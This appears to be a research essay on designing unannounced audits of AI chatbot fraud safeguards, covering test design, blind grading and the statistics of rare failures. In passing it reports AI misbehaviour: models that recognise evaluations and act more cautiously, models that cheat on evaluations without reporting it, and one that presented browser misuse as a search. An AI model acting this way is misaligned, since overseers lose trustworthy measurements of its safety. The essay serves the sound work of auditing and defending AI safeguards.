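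After the audit, the auditor can tell the company about it and ask it to identify the accounts used. A third party should hold the list of accounts from the start so that the auditor can't change it later. If the auditor used 40 accounts and the company names 50, of which 12 are correct, the company has found 30% of the auditor's accounts, far more than it could by luck among millions of users. If the company had recognised those 12 accounts during the audit and blocked everything they sent, a true block rate of 70% would have appeared as 79%, assuming every account sent the same number of prompts.

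However, the company may identify accounts in hindsight that it hadn't noticed during the audit. It also has a reason to guess wrong on purpose, because admitting that it recognised the auditor would cast doubt on a good result. Records of when it flagged or restricted each account would be better evidence, if the auditor can get them.

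## How should an unannounced audit of an AI safeguard be designed?

An auditor should first state the company's claim so that a test could disprove it, then send realistic new requests through ordinary accounts. Adding harmless requests and an announced test helps show why a safeguard fails as well as how often. The example here is an invented chatbot whose maker says it refuses to help write fraud messages.

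The closest real study is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). At the UK's AI Security Institute, they tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. They could change the models' hidden instructions, which customers of a chatbot app can't do, so they weren't testing products as sold. But much of their design would work in a covert audit.

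### Turning the claim into something measurable

Suppose the company's website says that the chatbot "refuses to assist with fraud". Before this claim can be tested, someone has to decide what counts as assistance and how often the chatbot may fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, similarly advises developers to turn a usage policy, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks, and to name the kind of attacker. The institute's blog listed no newer edition as of late October 2026.

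For the chatbot, the requirement might be:

*When an adult customer asks in English or Spanish for a message meant to trick someone into sending money or personal details, the chatbot provides one that is ready to send in no more than 5% of conversations. It refuses no more than 5% of similar honest requests.*

The measured failure rate depends heavily on whether a response must be "ready to send" to count as a failure. Mai and colleagues rated each response's usability on a six-point scale, where 3 meant a tailored draft that still needed work and 4 meant material ready for immediate use. Across all their tests, 11.5% of responses scored 3 or more, but only 5.6% scored 4 or more. An auditor who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could roughly halve or double the failure rate.

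The 5% limits are a matter of judgement. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could derive a limit from the harm it is willing to risk. The paper's hypothetical developer measures how long red teamers need to get past the safeguards, then estimates how many would-be offenders would put in that much time. This calculation still requires judgement because it depends on experts' estimates. If the company had made an absolute claim, as X did about Grok, no limit would be needed.

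The requirement is about ordinary customers, so the testers act as mystery shoppers and don't use jailbreaks. A good result wouldn't show that the chatbot can resist a skilled attacker.

Before sending the first message, the auditor should give a third party the requirement, the definition of failure and the rules for excluding faulty conversations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording any later change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

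### Finding realistic scenarios

Mai and colleagues used incident databases, crime reports and UK fraud law to divide a fraud into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims. Police and policy officials then reviewed the stages, scenarios, offender profiles, prompts and scoring rules in workshops. An audit of fraud messages could use the same method but concentrate on the stages where the offender impersonates someone and contacts the victim.

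Fraudsters hide what they do, and crime reports rarely name the AI model involved. A victim can show the police a scam message but doesn't know what the sender asked a chatbot to write. The auditor could therefore take the kinds of fraud from crime reports and the wording of requests from public collections of real chatbot conversations, such as WildChat. This seems sensible, but nobody has shown that the resulting requests resemble those of real offenders.

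An overall failure rate also needs an estimate of how common each kind of request is. Mai and colleagues report that in the UK, romance fraud costs £106 million a year, identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases, and impersonating a boss costs victims more than £10,000 on average. These figures justify including all three crimes, but they can't serve as weights, because one is a total, one a share of cases and one an average. Without better data, the auditor should report a separate rate for each kind of fraud.

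### Planning the variations

If testers made up conversations as they went along, all the Spanish ones might happen to be about banks, and nobody could tell whether the language or the subject had caused a failure. A grid of planned variations prevents this:

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pose as an employer, a romantic partner or a bank |
| Wording | Openly criminal, no reason given, or an innocent-sounding reason |
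| Persona | New customer, or one with weeks of ordinary use |
| Language | English or Spanish |
| Length | A single request, or a request late in a long conversation |
| Access | The app, or the interface for software developers |

The grid has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. Instead of testing them all, the auditor can test a well-chosen 36, called an orthogonal array, that includes every pair of settings equally often. Each pairing of purpose and wording would appear four times, and each pairing of language and access nine times. But the auditor could then miss or misattribute a weakness that depends on a particular combination, such as long Spanish conversations in the app.

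If the budget is tight, varying the wording and purpose of requests is probably most useful. In the statistical model that Mai and colleagues fitted to their usability scores, changing the stated intent had an effect of 2.86, changing the kind of fraud 1.92, and changing the offender's technical skill only 0.35. The effect of stated intent also depended on the kind of fraud. For identity theft, the models' average score was 1.17 out of 6 with openly criminal requests, close to complete refusal. Legitimate-sounding requests for the same information raised it to 1.89, a larger increase than for the other two frauds.

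The persona row may still be worth the effort, even though technical skill had only a small effect. Mai and colleagues didn't vary how long a customer had used the product, and familiarity made a large difference in the cigarette experiments.

Mai and colleagues used 12 fixed messages per conversation, whatever the model replied, which made it easier to isolate the effect of wording. But a real customer would react to a refusal or answer the model's questions. For long conversations, a reasonable compromise is to fix the opening message and give testers written rules for what follows. For example, testers might answer questions from a fact sheet about their persona, and rephrase a refused request once before stopping.

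The auditor should count each conversation as one result, since replies within a conversation affect one another. Mai and colleagues' 20,088 evaluations would then count as 1,674 results, one for each conversation.

Some products can also run programs on the customer's computer, which could reveal that the customer is an auditor. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite its staff's initial precautions. An auditor of such a product would have to disguise the computer as well as the account.

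### Adding harmless twins

The audit should pair each harmful request with a harmless one that has a similar subject, vocabulary and length. For example, if the harmful request asks for a message that impersonates a landlord to steal a deposit, the harmless one might ask for a message from a real landlord to a tenant who is late with the rent. The chatbot should refuse the first request and help with the second.

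Mai and colleagues wrote two versions of each request, one stating a criminal aim and the other giving a legitimate-sounding reason. Both versions asked for the same harmful information, so they don't work as a matched pair of harmful and harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would have got the best possible score.

Results for pairs are more informative than two separate rates. Suppose the auditor sends 100 pairs:

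| | Twin answered | Twin refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request blocked** | 62 | 8 |
| **Harmful request answered** | 29 | 1 |

The block rate is 70%, but the chatbot gave the right response to both requests in only 62 pairs. In eight pairs it refused both, perhaps reacting to vocabulary. The main failure is the 29 pairs in which it answered both.

Twins are hard to write well because a fake landlord and a real one could ask for the same message, and no safeguard could tell them apart from the text alone. The harmful request therefore has to contain some sign of the deception. Two people who haven't seen the auditor's labels should sort the requests into harmful and harmless, and the auditor should drop any pair they disagree on.

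The auditor should send each harmful request and its honest twin from separate accounts, so that the harmful request doesn't affect how the chatbot treats the honest one. The honest twins also make the accounts look more ordinary, because they lower the share of messages that are harmful.

### Grading without knowing the condition

Graders should see only the conversation and the scoring rules. The auditor removes dates and account names, shuffles the conversations and doesn't tell graders which requests the company had seen before or which accounts it knew about. Otherwise, a grader who expects new requests to fail might judge borderline replies to them more harshly.

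An AI grader is cheaper than people but makes mistakes. When Mai and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with human experts on usability, the agreement score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 among the experts. The International Network recommends checking an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. In this audit, the sample should include every condition, because an error that is more common in one condition can create a false gap. Suppose the chatbot actually blocks 80% of both old and new requests. If the grader misses a third of the failures on old requests and none on new ones, the measured block rates will be 87% for old requests and 80% for new ones.

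The auditor should score each reply by what it would let someone do, whatever its tone. In one of Mai and colleagues' tests, a model advised the user to be honest but also supplied invented backstories for dating profiles, and the response still scored 4 for usability. The auditor should also record refusals, error messages and empty replies separately. Otherwise errors will count as blocks, as they did in the Grok tests.

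Someone then has to read the transcripts. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post by Hamin and Edelman published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives advice on this. It covers AI models that get a high score by exploiting a loophole, for instance by looking up the answer online. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model its staff checked for cheating had attempted it, and the models didn't reliably report it.

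CAISI uses several AI reviewers to search its transcripts, starting with ones that flag too much. People then check what the reviewers flag, and disagreements between the reviewers help show which rules are unclear. CAISI also found that reviewers did better with concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore.

In the fraud audit, the same process could find different problems, such as a tester who forgot the persona, a reply that broke off halfway or an innocent request labelled as harmful. People should check a random sample of both blocked and unblocked conversations. Suppose an audit of 300 conversations finds 90 failures. If people reread only those 90 and overturn nine, the block rate rises from 70% to 73%. Any failures that the grader mistook for blocks would remain uncorrected, so the review could only change the block rate in the company's favor.

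### Comparing known and fresh items, announced and covert

A covert test on fresh items shows how well the chatbot protects people, but not why the company's own figure is higher. To investigate the cause, the auditor can combine a comparison of known and fresh items with a comparison of announced and covert delivery.

The auditor first writes 400 harmful requests and gives a random half to the company several months before testing. These 200 are the known items. The other 200 stay fresh and, because the split is random, should be about equally difficult. The auditor then randomly divides each half between the two kinds of delivery, which gives four groups of 100, and sends each request only once.

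Everything else should stay the same. Both deliveries use the same app, the same mix of personas and the same graders. For the announced test, the company also knows the dates and the accounts. Suppose these are the block rates:

| | Announced | Covert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known items** | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| **Fresh items** | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| **Difference** | 12 | 24 | |

The company would probably publish the 96% figure. The best estimate for customers making new requests is 70%. The 26-point difference has more than one cause.

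In the announced column, the results for known and fresh items differ by 12 points. The company knew about the test in both cases, so special treatment of the auditor's accounts can't easily explain the difference, and the random split makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely. The company has probably tuned the chatbot to the requests it received. In the covert column, where the product should behave as it does for customers, the test gap is 24 points.

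The bottom row shows a 14-point difference between fresh items in the announced and covert tests. Leaked items can't explain it, because the company hadn't seen either group. The model's ability to recognise tests probably doesn't explain it either, since the auditor assigned the requests at random and the model saw the same kinds of text in both tests. More probably, the company acted differently because it knew about the announced test, for example by making its filter stricter or having staff watch the accounts.

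The two-point difference on known items is harder to interpret because their block rate is 96% when the test is announced, which leaves little room for a large increase. On fresh items, announcing the test raises the odds of blocking from 70:30 to 84:16, a factor of 2.25. The same factor on known items would mean a covert rate of 91.4%, a difference of only 4.6 points. Most of the contrast between the 2-point and 14-point differences could therefore be a ceiling effect, rather than evidence that announcing the test matters only for unfamiliar requests. The two-point difference also amounts to only two conversations, since each group has 100 requests.

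How much of the 26-point drop is attributed to fresh items and how much to covert delivery depends on which change is made first. Starting from 96%, switching to fresh items lowers the rate by 12 points to 84%, and then switching to covert delivery lowers it by another 14 to 70%. In the opposite order, covert delivery lowers the rate by 2 points to 94%, and fresh items lower it by another 24 to 70%. Both calculations are correct, so the auditor should publish all four rates.

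Other results would suggest other causes, even with the same 96% for the company to publish:

| Known, announced | Known, covert | Fresh, announced | Fresh, covert | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95% | 71% | 70% | The company tuned the chatbot to the known items |
| 96% | 71% | 95% | 70% | The chatbot has stronger protection during announced tests, as Volkswagen's cars did |
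| 96% | 95% | 95% | 94% | The announced result is accurate, or the model recognises every test |

The last row shows a weakness of this design. If the model recognises all the auditor's requests as tests and becomes more cautious, all four rates rise and the differences between them may not reveal the change. The auditor would need separate checks for evaluation awareness.

The harmless twins can narrow down the explanation for the 14 points. If the chatbot refuses 9% of them in the covert test and 21% in the announced one, it was more cautious about everything during the announced test. If it refuses 9% in both, the company may have used a better safeguard for the announced test, perhaps with people reviewing the conversations.

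If the auditor sent all the covert requests first, an improvement to the chatbot before the announced test would look like special treatment for the test. Sending half of the covert requests before the announced test and half afterwards makes such an improvement easier to detect. Block rates on fresh items of 70% before the announced test, 84% during it and 70% afterwards would suggest that protection improved only for the test. If the rate stayed at 84% afterwards, the company has probably improved the product for everyone, or learned to recognise the auditor.

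No published study seems to have applied all four conditions to an AI safeguard. Each comparison has precedents, such as GSM1k and the tuberculosis studies, but combining the comparisons for a chatbot is a matter of judgement.

### Setting the calendar

The simplest unpredictable schedule is a weekly draw. If each week has a 1 in 13 chance of an audit, the company faces about four a year and can't relax after one finishes. The drawback is uneven coverage, with a 12% chance that any given half-year has no audits. Forcing an audit at the end of a quiet half-year would make that date predictable. Raising the weekly chance to 1 in 8 would keep the dates unpredictable and reduce the chance of an empty half-year to 3%, but would cost about 60% more.

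The auditor should also run an extra audit after each major change to the model or filter, starting after a random delay of up to three weeks so that the company can't prepare only for launch day. New public methods of getting around safeguards are another good reason to test, and they can prompt the AI Security Institute to run its own evaluations.

Auditors will still miss many changes. For example, the imaginary developer described by Clymer and colleagues retrains its filters every 24 hours. To catch some unannounced changes, an auditor can send the same set of perhaps 30 requests every month. The company will soon know these requests, but if the safeguard suddenly blocks fewer of them, the auditor can run a full audit.

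To compare results over time, the auditor needs fresh items that are as difficult as the earlier ones. One solution is to write 2,000 pairs of requests at the start, divide them at random into ten batches and use one batch for each audit. The auditor keeps the unused batches in reserve and sends them to no company or outside AI service. If the block rate falls from 80% on the first batch to 70% on the fourth, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

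To limit contamination, NIST is also testing AI models on hidden datasets in a secure environment, beginning with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). An audit through ordinary accounts doesn't have that protection, so it uses up a batch of test items each time.

The reserve will slowly go out of date as fraud changes. When the auditor adds new requests, a statistical model of item difficulty, like the one Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST propose for AI benchmarks, could help match them to the old ones. The auditor could collect the data for this by running both sets on downloadable models on a private computer, which wouldn't reveal the requests to any company. But the difficulty estimates might not transfer perfectly to the chatbot.

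### Keeping measurement apart from punishment

The people who measure the block rate should not decide whether to fine the company, just as the mystery shoppers in Chile played no part in fining fish vendors. If every covert request to a chatbot could lead directly to a fine, the company would have a stronger reason to look for the auditor's accounts. The auditor might also be tempted to choose requests that make a fine more likely.

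But complete separation would give the company little reason to improve. The measuring team could publish overall results, and a regulator could run its own test, with different items and accounts, before imposing a penalty. The Chilean evidence gives some support to separating measurement from enforcement, but nobody has compared this arrangement with a combined one for AI companies.

The two teams also need to agree in advance on how to handle urgent findings. If a tester discovers that the chatbot is giving out other customers' bank details, the company should hear about it that day, even if telling it reveals the audit.

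### Reporting failures and retiring items

A useful report identifies the weakness and the conditions in which it appears. For the chatbot, it might give a block rate of 45% in long Spanish conversations about romance scams, compared with 70% overall. It could include ten complete examples, chosen at random from the failures so that the company doesn't see only the most dramatic ones. That should be enough for engineers to reproduce the problem.

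The company shouldn't receive the rest of the failed requests, because it could patch them all. Its staff may still find them in the logs, so once the auditor has sent an item, it should be reused only in the stable set or to check a repair.

To check whether a repair works beyond the disclosed examples, the auditor needs unsent requests of the same kind from the reserve. Suppose the chatbot now blocks the ten disclosed examples in 98% of repeated tries. If it also blocks 90% of the reserve requests about romance scams in long Spanish conversations, the company has largely fixed the weakness, but if it blocks only 50%, the company has mostly patched the examples.

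The public needs the block rates, the number of requests and a description of the method, but not the requests themselves. Mai and colleagues similarly share their prompts, detailed scoring rules and code only with verified researchers who ask. CAISI recommends sharing transcripts from a representative subset of tasks, which lets outsiders check the work while the other tasks stay hidden. In a fraud audit, even those transcripts would need editing if the chatbot had written a usable scam.

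### How the plan compares with UK and US advice

Under the AI Security Institute's five-step principles, a developer states the requirements, lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is sufficient. The institute recommends having outsiders gather or review the evidence. The fraud audit follows much the same order, but the institute's summary doesn't mention unannounced tests. The institute also accepts results on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, and many items in those datasets would already be known.

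An audit can check assumptions that a developer working through these steps would have to make. The argument by Clymer and colleagues, which builds on the principles, depends on the test requests representing real ones and on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. An outside auditor with fresh, realistic requests can look for evidence against both.

The developer also has advantages, such as being able to test one safeguard at a time, while an outsider usually sees only the combined result. In Clymer and colleagues' paper, the developer tests account bans separately. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a penalty to their time. A covert auditor can't arrange this. The best substitute is to send only one or two harmful requests from most accounts, and to use a separate group of accounts to find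 out what happens to customers who keep making harmful requests.

CAISI's advice on cheating is meant to stop a model from appearing more capable than it is, whereas the fraud audit checks whether a product appears safer than it is. Reading transcripts and holding back some test items help with both. But CAISI also recommends stating the rules clearly in the prompt, which would ruin a covert test. In one old prompt, CAISI warned the model that its actions would be monitored and that it could "fail the interview". A covert auditor has to put the rules in the testers' instructions instead.

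The official advice supports some parts of the plan, while others depend on indirect evidence or judgement:

| Choice | UK principles (summary) | CAISI's advice on cheating | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable claim | Recommended | Clear task rules | Judgement, with wide agreement |
| Fresh items | Not mentioned | Keep some items hidden | Good evidence that scores on known items can mislead |
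| Covert delivery | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Strong evidence from cars and clinics, little from AI |
| Varied wording | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Direct evidence from Mai and colleagues and from rewritten safety tests |
| Harmless twins | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Evidence of over-refusal, but judgement about how to write twins |
| Transcript review | Not mentioned | Recommended | Direct evidence from tests of AI agents |
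| Random dates | Regular reassessment | Not mentioned | Theory and one experiment in fish markets |
| Separate enforcement | Outside review | Not mentioned | Mostly judgement |

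## How many probes are needed, and what can the result show?

With about 300 independent test requests, or probes, an auditor can rule out a failure rate much above 1%. Detecting a fall in the block rate from 95% to 85% takes about 140 probes in each group. The auditor needs many more probes to detect rarer failures or smaller differences, or if the requests resemble one another. A good result for ordinary customers is also weak evidence that the safeguard would withstand someone who repeatedly tries to get past it.

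### What a clean result allows

Suppose a safeguard blocks all $n$ harmful requests in an audit. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 probes without a failure, the safeguard could still fail on up to 1% of requests. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 probes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

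A safeguard with a 1% failure rate may still provide poor protection. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Repeated attempts are not always independent. If 1% of wordings always get through and the rest never do, repeating one randomly chosen wording 100 times gives only a 1% chance of success. Trying 100 different wordings raises that chance to about 63%. Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. In the US AI Safety Institute's hijacking tests, 25 attempts raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been nearly 100%.

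The usual margin of error, $\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is misleading for small audits. If a safeguard blocks every request, the margin is zero, as if the auditor were certain that the safeguard never fails. If it blocks 19 of 20, the formula gives a block rate between 85% and 105%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 76% to 99%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for fewer than a few hundred items. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) cites research that found the formula can be inaccurate with 100 or fewer.

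### Detecting a fall in the block rate

To find out whether a safeguard does worse on fresh items than on known ones, the auditor has to compare two groups. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of independent items needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

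where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two block rates. For 95% and 85% this gives 137, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 140. The table uses the more exact formula.

| Block rate falls from 95% to | Independent items per group |
|---|---|
| 70% | 35 |
| 85% | 140 |
| 90% | 435 |
| 92% | 1,060 |

An audit with 100 items per group, like the fraud-message audit, would detect the fall to 85% only about two-thirds of the time. Subtracting a reference safeguard's gap adds two more uncertain rates, so detecting a difference of the same size takes roughly twice as many items per group.

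Sending the same items to both safeguards can reduce the number of probes needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparisons on the same items because they cancel some of the shared noise. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing AI models, can include the items' shared difficulty in its power calculations.

### Five versions of the same request

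Variants of one scenario, like AdvBench's near-copies, provide less evidence than independent requests. With $m$ variants per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the auditor needs more items by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each scenario has five variants with a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs three times as many items, so the 140 per group become 420, or 84 scenarios. This still saves some work, because without variants the auditor would need 140 scenarios per group. But at that correlation, the number of scenarios can't fall below 70, however many variants the auditor adds.

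The same correction applies to clean results. If 300 blocked requests came from 60 scenarios with five variants each, they carry about as much information as 100 independent requests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 1%. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because it contains no failures to check for clustering. A cautious auditor would count only the 60 scenarios, which gives a limit of 5%.

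### Shops that fail only some of the time

Repeated tobacco checks show how many violators a single test can miss. In *A Practical Way to Estimate Retail Tobacco Sales Violation Rates More Accurately*, Levinson and Patnaik (2013) had 11 supervised minors try to buy cigarettes at all 671 tobacco shops in three Colorado counties, then had minors try again at many of them. Clerks sold cigarettes on 16.8% of first visits and 15.7% of second visits, and 25.3% of shops sold to a minor at least once.

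If the same shops always failed, the combined figure would also be about 16% or 17%. If every visit were independent, it would be about 30%:

$$1 - (1-0.168)(1-0.157) = 0.299$$

The actual figure is between the two, but this needn't mean that some shops were consistently worse than others. Not every shop had two checks, because the minors didn't return where staff had firmly told them not to. There were 1,079 attempts, so at most 408 shops can have had a second visit. Allowing for this, independent failures would produce a combined figure of about 25%, almost exactly what Levinson and Patnaik found.

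This comparison is rough, because the shops without a second visit were probably stricter than the rest. But the results clearly don't fit the idea that the same shops always fail. Many shops that passed on one visit sold cigarettes on the other, perhaps because the buyer and the clerk could both differ between visits, as Lee and colleagues point out.

Levinson and Patnaik recommend the two-visit test as more accurate because it caught about 50% more shops than a single visit. It is better at finding shops that sometimes sell to minors, but its 25% failure rate is not a teenager's chance of buying cigarettes on a given visit, which was about 16%. With ten independent visits at that rate, 83% of shops would fail at least once.

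AI safeguards can fail intermittently too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small downloadable models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the team collected 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced harmful help at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

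With so many answers, even a very accurate grader could create false failures. If it wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once. Olmo's much lower figure suggests this grader made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's answers, so grading errors probably don't explain most of Llama's increase.

The number of tries can also change which product looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful help on no more requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but it did worse after 1,000 tries per request. An auditor should therefore report the number of tries and use the same number for every product.

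Repeating a request does not show how a model responds to other wordings. Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and some changed the probability of harmful help by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst paraphrase. An auditor who has 1,000 probes and wants to estimate an average failure rate should usually send 1,000 different requests once each, but has to repeat some requests to find out which ones fail intermittently.

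### The average customer

Measuring how often ordinary customers receive harmful help requires a representative sample of their conversations. The best evidence on how far test scores can differ from a model's behavior in ordinary use comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who compared real ChatGPT conversations with a standard test made of prompts that had previously caused failures.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the test's prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to 0.0%. In real use, such failures fell only slightly, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, both models failed 0.0% of the test's prompts, but the failure rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. These comparisons don't show that OpenAI tuned the models to the test. The rates in real use also depend on how many people make harmful requests, which may have changed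 between the two models.

Replaying real conversations with the new model correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 comparisons, against 16 for the standard test. But this method needs very large samples to find rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

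For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set a less ambitious limit before looking at the results. With about 700,000 replies, they expected to detect any new kind that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. The $3/n$ rule would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000, but they required at least ten examples before assuming that they would notice a pattern in their audit. They also allowed for up to ten different new kinds, since each one is another chance to miss something.

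Outside auditors could use WildChat instead. Estimates based on 100,000 of its conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI data.

A large sample doesn't correct for an unrealistic test. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, apparently because the simulation didn't reproduce the product closely enough. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it wouldn't have accounted for this difference.

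### The determined attacker

A person who tries many requests needs only one to work, so their chance of success depends mostly on the safeguard's weakest points. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how weak those points are from a fairly small test. They estimate the probability that each request will produce the harmful behaviour, including requests that didn't produce it on a single try. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

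The prediction relies on a pattern in $Q(n)$, the failure probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Each time $n$ grows tenfold, $-\log Q(n)$ tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, or $10^{-3}$, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%, or $10^{-2}$. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size. Two more such steps, to $n = 100{,}000$, give $10^{-0.89}$, so we would expect the worst of 100,000 requests to fail about 13% of the time.

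When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer that a safeguard with no failures in testing will probably fail as requests increase, but not to certify a precise failure rate. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates this assumption, so the auditor still needs a red team and should report how much time and how many attempts the team used.

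Other methods for estimating rare failures are hard to use in a covert audit. Angell and colleagues can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, but only by altering a copy of the model, which outsiders usually don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary access. It finds the prompts with the most extreme responses, searches similar prompts for worse responses, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the second, the combined probability is 1%.

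Eshra and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured excessively long answers, not harmful help. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the resulting probabilities aren't estimates for real use.

### Allowing for grading mistakes

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a safeguard fails on 10 of 1,000 requests. A grader that catches nine of those failures but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 replies will report about 29 failures, nearly three times the true number.

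Missed failures make a clean result less reassuring. If a grader catches a share $s$ of real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean probes becomes about $3/(ns)$. For 300 probes and a grader that catches half of the failures, the limit is about 2%.

An auditor can correct an AI grader's failure rate by having people recheck a random sample, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the grader marks 12% of 1,000 replies as failures. People then recheck a random 100 of these replies, of which the grader marked 12. They reject four of those marks and find one failure it missed, which leaves nine failures. The grader's rate was 3 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting that from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 9% for all 1,000 replies.

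The 95% interval for that estimate is roughly 4% to 14%, only slightly narrower than the interval from the 100 human grades alone. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of human grades, so grading thousands more replies with AI would barely reduce it. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that with 40 or fewer human grades, one common refinement of the method made the estimates look more certain than they were.

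### Testing many products

An auditor who tests enough products will eventually find a bad result by chance. If none of 20 products has a test gap, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The same problem arises if the auditor tests one product in 20 languages and reports only the worst result.

*evalci* offers two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't small enough. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of reported findings that are false alarms, so it is better suited to choosing products for a closer look. Either correction has to include every comparison the auditor made, not just the interesting ones.

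Stricter thresholds require larger samples. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 270 items per group at a threshold of 0.05/20, compared with about 140 at 0.05. An auditor could instead use a smaller first test to pick out suspicious products, then retest only those on new items.

### Wording the verdict

A fair verdict compares the whole confidence interval, not just the measured rate, with a limit set before the audit. For an audit of 300 independent requests with a failure limit of 5%, the wording could be:

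| Failures | 95% interval | Verdict | Fair wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (2%) | 0.9% to 4.3% | Pass | "The failure rate was below the 5% limit for the kinds of request tested." |
| 30 (10%) | 7.1% to 13.9% | Fail | "The failure rate was above the 5% limit. The cause is not yet known." |
| 12 (4%) | 2.3% to 6.9% | Inconclusive | "The true failure rate could be above or below the 5% limit." |

Auditors should also report each verdict with the audit dates, the product version if known, the kinds of request and the number of tries. A pass doesn't justify a broad claim that the chatbot is safe, because the requests came from mystery shoppers rather than determined attackers. Auditors also shouldn't accuse the company of cheating after a fail, since the result doesn't establish intent.

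Inconclusive results will be common for products close to the limit. In this example, a product passes if it fails no more than seven times. A product with a true failure rate of 4% meets the requirement but would pass less than one time in ten, while one with a true rate of 2% would pass about three times in four. The auditor should calculate these chances before testing and decide whether a larger sample is worth the cost.

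Suppose an audit tests for tuning and finds that a safeguard blocks 95 of 100 known items and 90 of 100 fresh ones. The 5-point gap isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points. The audit was too small to rule out a gap of up to about 12 points, so it would be wrong to report that there is no gap.

More serious accusations need stronger evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims and favours reporting the size and uncertainty of an effect over a yes or no. At that threshold, an auditor would need about 240 items per group to claim that disclosing the test items had raised a block rate from 85% to 95%.

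After an inconclusive result, the auditor may want to send more requests. Stopping as soon as the result crosses the limit would make a false pass or fail more likely, because each new look at the data is another chance for a fluke. The auditor should decide in advance how many extra batches to allow, and use a stricter threshold at each look to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

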